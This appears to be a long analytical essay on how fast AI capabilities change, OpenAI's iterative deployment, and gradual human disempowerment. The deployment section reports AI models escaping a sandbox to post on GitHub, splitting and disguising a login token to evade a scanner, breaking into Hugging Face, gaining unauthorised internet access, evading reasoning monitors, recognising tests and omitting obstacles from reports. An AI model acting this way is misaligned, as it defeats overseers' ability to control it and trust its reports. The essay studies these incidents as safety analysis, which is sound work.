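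There are good reasons to distrust the larger ratio. Until March 2026, METR's software contained a mistake that made its curves too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. Occasional failures on very easy tasks still flatten the curve. METR tested this effect on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Across recent models, using other reasonable curves cuts the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Claude Opus 4.5, the wait would be only about 7 months.

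In METR (2026), one of METR's researchers had already warned against reading too much into these numbers. The post gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 4 hours 49 minutes estimate. It describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought. The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, and better results on long tasks can lower it. The post adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Under the assumptions in the table, the example task would reach 98% after a little over three years. It would take nearly six years to reach 99.9%, which Rabanser and colleagues treat as a minimum for high-stakes work without supervision. METR says that it cannot measure horizons at such success rates without far more tasks.

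In January 2026, METR replaced the old task set, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and the figures in the table pass 16 hours within its first eight months.

The same page gives an example of what a 50% success rate looks like in practice. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over 2 hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a single new model may take one task from certain failure to certain success while the average over all tasks rises smoothly. A person whose job consists largely of that task could reasonably call the change sudden.

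Evidence from a wider range of work points to slower change. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves a little on everything at once. They asked experienced workers to rate more than 60,000 responses by 41 models to text-based tasks from across the American economy, and counted a response as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

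In their data, the chance of success hardly depended on the length of the task. If the success rate is 60% for one task, it is about 53% for a task that takes ten times as long. With the steeper curve they estimated from METR's data, it would be about 34%. When the curve is flat, progress raises success rates a little for tasks of every length, so no group of tasks suddenly comes within reach. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, going from 50% to 80% takes three to four years.

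Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters most. METR's tasks have definite right answers, while theirs include much open-ended writing and advice. Their method could also make AI progress look smoother than it is. Every task had to fit into a written prompt, with answers limited to 700 words, so the study left out work that involves opening files or several rounds of discussion. The team tested whether errors in workers' estimates of task length could explain the flat curve, and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large.

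Steady progress could plausibly take AI from unreliable to usable on a software task in six months to two years. For written office work, several years is a better estimate. Both are fast compared with the time a training course or a new law takes. These estimates are for what AI can do when somebody has prepared the task, not how soon a firm would rely on it.

### Which changes last

How long a sudden change lasts depends largely on whether somebody has both the power to reverse it and a reason to. Google could switch off AI Overviews, but Pichai told Google's developers that people who use its AI features search more. Agarwal and Sen found no such increase from overviews. Publishers have the strongest reason to want the old results page back, but they can't restore it. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a turning point for anybody, since a website that depends on search traffic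 can name the date when its business changed, though for people searching it replaced one small habit with another.

The flattery in GPT-4o was temporary because OpenAI wanted to remove it. A similar update can produce lasting changes when the new behaviour suits the provider and users don't object. OpenAI's trial results show how easily a fault can seem to meet both conditions.

A provider loses money and customers during an outage, so it works to restore service. Its customers still depend on it afterward, unless they pay for a second provider or learn to manage without the service for a day. If they do neither and adoption keeps growing, the next outage may affect more people than the last.

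The Hugging Face intrusion was also brief, although a company cannot be sure after an intrusion that its secrets are safe. Any lasting effect on people outside the industry would come from how governments and developers react. A useful capability, by contrast, tends to stay useful. Once an agent handles invoices well enough to be worth the risk, a firm has little reason to stop using it, even though its competitors may take years to adopt one.

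## Releasing AI in steps in order to learn from use

A company that can change a product for hundreds of millions of people in a day can also choose to make each change small. OpenAI has built much of its public case on safety around that choice. It practises iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to the public to learn from their use. Staged release is narrower, since it concerns only who gets a single system first. A company can do one without the other. For example, ChatGPT was one in a series of systems, but it was open on its first day to anyone who wanted an account.

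### From GPT-2 to a series of systems

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions because it worried that people would use the largest to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Two mid-sized versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

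Four years later, the company had made release in steps a general principle. In a February 2023 essay about planning for AGI, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are relatively low. Developers would also face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI added that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing systems began to outweigh the benefits. It also expected even a transition that started slowly to go quickly in its final stages.

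OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, ties gradual release to a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI once saw the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could only practise for the moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power deserves. OpenAI says this is why it held back GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

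Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the gradual release already followed the philosophy of iterative development, and that many safety experts appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time. The release schedule supports his view, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months and looked for misuse along the way. That is hard to tell apart from learning from one system before releasing the next.

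The dispute affects what OpenAI counts as a mistake. A precaution can be right even if the danger never appears. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a delay that loses 2 units of benefit would prevent it. The delay is worthwhile because it prevents an expected 5 units of harm, but 19 times out of 20 it will look like an overreaction. A company that judges its precautions only by their outcomes will learn to drop them.

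Altman argued in 2023 that waiting until each system is known to be safe has its own danger, which AI researchers call compute overhang. Chips keep improving and accumulating while developers hold back, so whoever resumes first can train a much larger model at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. On this view, steady releases now make later progress smoother. The argument assumes that nobody limits the hardware during the delay.

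### Four conditions

A smooth series of systems doesn't guarantee that anybody learns from it. Somebody has to notice when the current system fails. The failure has to be recoverable, so that there is still a chance to apply the lesson. It has to be informative, meaning that it reveals something that will also be true of the next system. And the fix has to arrive before the next system does. OpenAI doesn't set out its argument in this form, but it needs all four conditions. The condition about timing is

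d + f < g

where d is the time it takes to notice a failure, f the time it takes to fix it and g the gap before the next system. For the flattery in GPT-4o, d and f together came to about five days.

### Noticing failures

How much use it takes to reveal a failure depends on how rare the failure is. If a model does something seriously wrong in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing at least one case in n sessions is

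chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 sessions and a 95% chance in a trial of 30,000. If 500 million people each had one session a week, the same failure would happen 50,000 times a week. Wider release reveals more about a system but also causes more harm, so developers can release it in stages to get some of the information before causing most of the harm.

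OpenAI published its best evidence that use reveals what tests miss in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The company had been monitoring its employees' use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI set it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on GitHub.

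In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the full token never appeared in the code being scanned. OpenAI's controls checked steps one at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause it. When the team replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out, so the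 low rating may partly reflect luck.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered its critics point by point, but this report is the closest it has come to a reply. The report concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The evidence is good, but it concerns a small number of closely monitored OpenAI staff, whereas in 2023 the company used "deployment" mainly to mean releasing systems to the public.

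It also helped that the model had stated, in its comments and its reasoning, that it was trying to get round the scanner. OpenAI relies heavily on reading this reasoning (the chain of thought), which models write out before they answer or act. It tries not to reward or punish what the reasoning contains, so that training gives the model no incentive to hide a bad plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September that the company is becoming less able to rely on this method. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

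The trend continued in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the model evaded this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust.

OpenAI found some failures only when it went back to look for them. After the Hugging Face breach, it reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Harms too small to stand out in any one session would be even harder to find this way.

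### Undoing failures

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on its own computers. It could not have withdrawn GPT-2 from people who had downloaded it, so at each stage of that release it could hold back only the next larger version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thinks a developer can responsibly release closed models much more aggressively, because it has better options when something goes wrong.

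Even in closed use, some things can't be undone. The result that OpenAI's long-running model posted on GitHub was a better way to adjust the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one from a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak did no damage, but taking down the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted a password or a method of attack.

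*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that nobody could recover from some failures. It presents its author's views, not the institute's. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, its developers should wait until they know how to avoid that, and that scientists have no duty to run an experiment they expect to be fatal. It compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with advertisements in which the tobacco industry questioned the link between smoking and cancer, and says OpenAI should have to prove its plan safe before it proceeds.

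He objects most to OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI itself says this is "not yet proven". An AI system able to solve the problem might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are.

This is not an argument against releasing a chatbot that its developer can switch off. OpenAI also accepts the principle in part. In its 2025 statement, it acknowledges that a model's risks may become unacceptable, in which case it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. The disagreement is over whether developers can recognise an unrecoverable failure before it happens.

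OpenAI's other protection is to use several layers of safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail at once. If four layers each fail one time in ten, independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But Mowshowitz expects them to fail together, because the skills that let a model defeat its safety training would also help it mislead testers and avoid monitors. If the layers always failed together, all four would fail one time in ten. He advises treating the extra layers as perhaps one more chance rather than four.

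### Learning about the next system

There is some evidence that lessons carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests drawn from real use.

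Later that month, the company canceled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A perfect score on a test built from one incident was not enough to establish how the next version would behave.

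Mowshowitz predicted this kind of problem. He agrees that releasing models helps on balance for now. But he expects "phase changes", in which precautions that worked for one model stop working for the next, and thinks OpenAI should use iterative deployment partly to find out when to stop. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model as plausible past examples. These are his impressions, not measured breaks from a trend, and AI Impacts' ten-year threshold might exclude all of them.

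His argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, however, because a safeguard can fail suddenly while the capability it guards against grows smoothly. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete has grown quickly but fairly steadily. OpenAI's controls on single actions were adequate while models gave up at the first obstacle, but not once a model would work for an hour to get past one.

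Pachocki gives another reason lessons may not transfer. The agents in the Hugging Face breach did not trick people into helping them, but they crossed other boundaries that their training should also have taught them to respect. He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from training to new situations, and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI similarly warned that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

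### Fixing failures in time

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI predicted that the world after AGI will differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. MIRI's author finds it odd to call such a change continuous and therefore manageable, because being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it safe. He slightly overstates OpenAI's claim when he says it expects centuries of change within a few years, since OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years. But he is right that smooth progress can still leave too little time for fixes. If a slightly better model comes every month, developers have only a month to fix one model's problems before the next arrives.

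The events of 2026 show how tight the timing has become.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI pauses its long-running model, adds monitoring and restores limited internal use |
| 11–13 July | Agents in an OpenAI evaluation break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the breach to its agents and publishes its report on the long-running model |
| August | OpenAI pauses training by trial and reward for models it means to release |
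| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large training run with new safeguards |
| 20 September | A research model in training gains limited internet access |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training, with no internet access |

When the test agents broke out, OpenAI already had monitoring that worked for its employees' use of a persistent model, but it did not protect the part of the company testing the agents. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, those agents were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability.

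The September incident came 23 days after the large training run restarted. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's own account, reports that the model exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This system shortens f for failures somebody has noticed, but it does not shorten d.

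A developer can apply what it learns from one model to the next only if feedback comes quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. Programmers can find a bug and OpenAI can fix it in that time. A law firm may need longer just to decide whether to use the model, in which case OpenAI cannot learn from the firm's experience before replacing it.

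Releasing a system may speed up the development of the next one. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mainly acted as a starting gun, drawing far more money and attention to language models. If so, the release gave OpenAI and the public more experience but left them less time to learn from it before the next system arrived.

Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expects jumps in capability over the next few years to be at least as large as recent ones. The best argument he sees for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI. He would still slow down when necessary, and wants widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they go further.

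### Restricted and withheld releases

Developers have responded to stronger models partly by giving fewer people access. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, then extended it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full hacking abilities.

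Restricting access to a model makes failures easier to contain, but it weakens the other half of OpenAI's 2023 argument. Hospitals and schools cannot get used to a system they do not have access to, and public officials have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. A first stage that lasts days also leaves little time to learn. OpenAI took nine months to fully release GPT-2, a much weaker model.

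*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI cancelled the launch during a fierce contest with Anthropic, which suggests that it will stop when it finds a serious fault. But testing revealed the problem before the public had used the model, so the case supports careful testing more than it supports learning from release.

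GPT-6.2 arrived seven weeks later. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz thinks that merely matching the earlier scores amounts to a decline, because tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them.

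Since September, OpenAI has put more emphasis on what developers should show before they proceed. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training by trial and reward on the most advanced models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and release to outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The company acknowledges that this slows its releases.

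ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI had called for independent audits before release. It announced the agreements after California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman want common standards partly because pausing in September made OpenAI lose ground to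 competitors.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

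## Harm that builds up without a single event

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because many users noticed something was wrong. Suppose instead that a chatbot made each user slightly more willing every month to let it make decisions for them. No single conversation would look like a failure, and there would be no bad update to withdraw. Gradual change gives people time to respond, but they have to notice the problem first.

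Accumulative risk is the risk of severe harm from many smaller harms that add up and interact. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, traces it to ordinary daily use, in which harm can develop through repetition and feedback without any one event clearly breaking a rule. Dangers such as an engineered pathogen or a failing power grid get more attention because people can easily imagine them. Developers' tests have a similar focus. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six catastrophic risks from AI. Developers typically test for three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, but not for gradual loss of control.

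### From small harms to a threshold

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writing about existential risk from AI pictures a sudden catastrophe. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system that, told to make paperclips, turns the world's resources into paperclips, people included. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and sets an accumulative hypothesis beside it. On the decisive hypothesis, one system reaches everywhere and nothing holds it back. On the accumulative one, many systems do limited damage, and the path to catastrophe has four steps:

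1. Different AI systems cause local harm. Fake videos, for instance, make voters doubt genuine ones.
2. The harm spreads along particular connections. Defendants start to dispute genuine recordings in court, and bank customers stop trusting calls from their bank.
3. Harms from different sources feed one another. A government that fears disorder increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government increases surveillance again.
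4. Society gets worse at correcting itself, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, nobody believes official announcements, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

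The scenario is a thought experiment, with no estimate of how likely it is. It also fits her own definition poorly, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids is not a small disruption, and neither are the engineered pathogens that private laboratories produce earlier in the story.

She leaves open where the threshold lies. An invented model shows why there might be one at all. Let x be the damage to a country's institutions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and d the new damage that AI adds each year. Suppose that the country repairs some of it:

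repair per year = 0.2 × x × (1 − x/100)

Repair increases with damage at first, because people notice and respond. It peaks at 5 points a year when damage x reaches 50, then decreases because the courts, newspapers and agencies that do the repairing have been damaged too. If new damage d is below 5 points a year, total damage settles at the level where repair matches d. But if damage passes a second, higher level, repair falls behind for good.

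| New damage per year (d) | Damage settles at | Damage runs away above | Largest shock the country can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 3.2 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 4.2 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 4.8 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 5.0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Raising d from 1.8 to 3.2 reduces the country's safety margin by 20 points, and so does raising it from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase one seventh the size. In the model, delay also makes damage harder to reverse. At x = 75, damage will start to fall if d drops below 3.75, but at x = 90, d has to drop below 1.8.

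Real institutions behave like this if damage weakens their ability to repair it, but sometimes damage strengthens that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading. Chin takes the other side, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex, tightly connected systems small faults can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended.

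### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human influence that doesn't require an attack or a collapse. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more than it seems. No one has yet observed how such systems behave when they can run without people.

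Businesses serve ordinary people because they have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most income would go to whoever owned the AI, or to firms that AI systems ran, and businesses would produce what those buyers wanted. Firms would have good reasons to use AI in place of workers, since it can work without rest and employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not.

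Culture has also depended on people. An ideology needs followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas, that limit weakens. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data. Unrelated models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

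### A state that no longer depends on its taxpayers

An invented country can illustrate the argument. Its national income is 100 billion, of which 60 billion is wages and 40 billion is profits, and the government taxes both at 30%. It collects 30 billion, including 18 billion from wages. Over the next few decades, AI triples national income to 300 billion while total wages stay at 60 billion. The government now collects 90 billion, but still only 18 billion from wages.

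The government's budget has tripled and nobody's pay has fallen, but the share of its revenue that comes from wages has dropped from 60% to 20%. In the first year, a general strike would have stopped both wages and profits, and so almost all the government's revenue. In the last year, a strike would cost the government at most a fifth of its revenue if the AI systems kept running. The government also has less reason to pay for good schools, since its revenue depends much less on what its citizens can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

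Next the government automates the police and the army. A government that relies on human soldiers has to avoid orders they would refuse, and can't mistreat their families too badly. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance would make protests easier to predict and stop. Then officials begin to use AI to draft and interpret laws, which become more detailed until citizens need AI to understand them.

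The government could share out the gains by taxing AI profits and paying everybody an income. That would solve poverty but worsen citizens' loss of influence. They would depend on the state for their living, and the state would have less reason to listen to them because it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because an attempt to fix an economic problem makes a political one worse.

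Relative disempowerment would leave people well off but deciding little. If the process went further, it could become absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the relative case as serious in itself, since people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing their influence over where civilisation goes.

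The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly off resources such as oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries with generous public spending. Their actual situation supports the argument better, because their governments provide for citizens but give them little say. Norway, by contrast, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, although it also still taxes its workers heavily. Institutions built beforehand may therefore survive a change in where a government's money comes from.

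### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts treat technology as the driver of events and people as onlookers, and that the only feedback they include makes things worse. But people have resisted before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

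Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, the expectation of overwhelming AI could cause upheaval before any such system exists. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it could slow AI development, redirect it or prevent it. He also doubts that one gradual process would unfold everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party keeps closer control over companies.

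Jedlička is right that neither account says much about organised conflict, but he overstates the case. Kasirzadeh's chart of accumulating harm includes temporary recoveries, and she describes a society whose ability to correct itself weakens, which implies that it had some ability to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protest, but expect them to lose force once employers and governments can manage without the people taking part. They also expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of that money influencing politicians and public opinion.

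Jedlička's examples are consistent with that. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed them to write scripts. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and he says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resistance seems most likely to work while people are still needed, which is also when the loss of influence is hardest to see.

Countries taking different approaches may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which give up some of AI's economic benefits to preserve their citizens' influence will fall behind, so that the strongest economies are those where people have the least say. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment. He also thinks events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently without warning.

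### Serious or existential?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI may do widespread harm without any dramatic event. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, a weaker free press and mass surveillance among these harms. They write that if AI is a normal technology, such harms matter far more than takeover scenarios, though they consider them "unlikely to be existential". They also disagree with Kasirzadeh about the cause. Her account depends largely on attackers, while they worry about what ordinary companies and governments will do with AI in their own interest.

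Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent is the Industrial Revolution, whose harsh working conditions and exploitation provoked socialism. But labour movements drew their strength from factory owners' need for workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving to work that machines can't yet do, which will increasingly mean controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, leaving nowhere to move to. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the disempowerment argument loses its main premise. Job figures from 2025 and 2026 fit their view but can't settle the matter, since both sides would expect few job losses this early.

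Kasirzadeh also addresses the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's societies depend on one another far more, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be irreversible, since most economies recovered within a few years.

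### Signs that could be measured

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people have already given up their authority. It suggests following the same systems over time, much as doctors follow patients in long-term studies. Kulveit and colleagues propose what to follow:

- in the economy, labour's share of income, the share going to AI, and how many major company decisions AI systems make
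- in culture, how much widely read or watched material people create, and how many people have close relationships with AI
- in politics, how complex laws become, and how far AI takes part in writing and applying them.

Most of these are proposals without figures. Labour's share of income has a long record, but it can mislead when read alongside wages. In one of the group's scenarios, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising pay would therefore not show that workers were safe, and neither does the small number of job losses that firms have so far attributed to AI.

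*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could leave users with a distorted view of reality, value judgments that weren't really their own, or plans to act against their own values. The paper calls this situational disempowerment and distinguishes it from deferring to good advice. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common in personal matters such as relationships and became more frequent over time.

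For a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate below one in 1,000 could still mean up to 100,000 cases daily. The study measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and covered one company's product. Users tended to give the worrying conversations better ratings, so a company that trained its models on user approval could, as with GPT-4o's flattery, increase the problem while satisfaction scores improved.

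These conversations also fall far short of the permanent, society-wide loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The researchers suggest that the two could be linked if people working with AI produce work that reflects their values less well but costs less. That work might outcompete other work, and more of the economy would then drift away from what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Suppose a court's judges work from AI-drafted judgments, and the share they substantially change falls from 30% to 5% in three years. The drafts may have improved, or the judges may have stopped reading them closely, and the figure alone doesn't show which. To find out, the court could insert known errors into some drafts and count how many the judges catch.

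Good measurements of slow harm might still get less attention than more urgent news. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a speculative scenario, set around 2049, in which governments rush from one visible crisis to the next while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. The paper offers no data, but the pattern is familiar from other slow problems.

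### When dependence becomes costly to reverse

People can rely on AI without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic means of regaining it. It stresses that dependence need not lead to this. Much therefore depends on how long people would still be able to regain influence, and there is little evidence on how hard that would be.

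Jedlička describes lock-in, in which sunk costs, routines and the need to match what others do make an early choice hard to undo. Before the American Civil War, railways in the United States used more than twenty track widths. Once most lines had adopted one standard, a company could still have built track of a different width, but its trains could not have run on those lines.

Losing skills can also prevent an institution from going back to working without AI. A hypothetical tax office has 1,000 experienced assessors when AI takes over their work. It stops hiring, and 15% of those remaining leave each year. After five years about 444 are left, fewer than the 500 the office would need to assess returns by hand again.

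| Years since the change | Assessors left | Time needed to return to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 522 | None |
| 5 | 444 | 1 year |
| 10 | 197 | 2 years |
| 24 | 20 | 5 years |

The last column assumes that each assessor can train one newcomer a year. The office crosses its first threshold between years 4 and 5, although nothing visible happens then and the AI system may be working perfectly. After that the delay grows slowly, until the last assessor leaves and nobody is left to teach the work. The numbers would be worse if newcomers did not come forward. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon have, so a shortage could begin before the office automates anything.

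An office could shorten the delay by hiring from other offices, but not if they had all switched to AI in the same years. So even if the national adoption curve is smooth, there may be a fairly short period in which most organisations lose the ability to go back.

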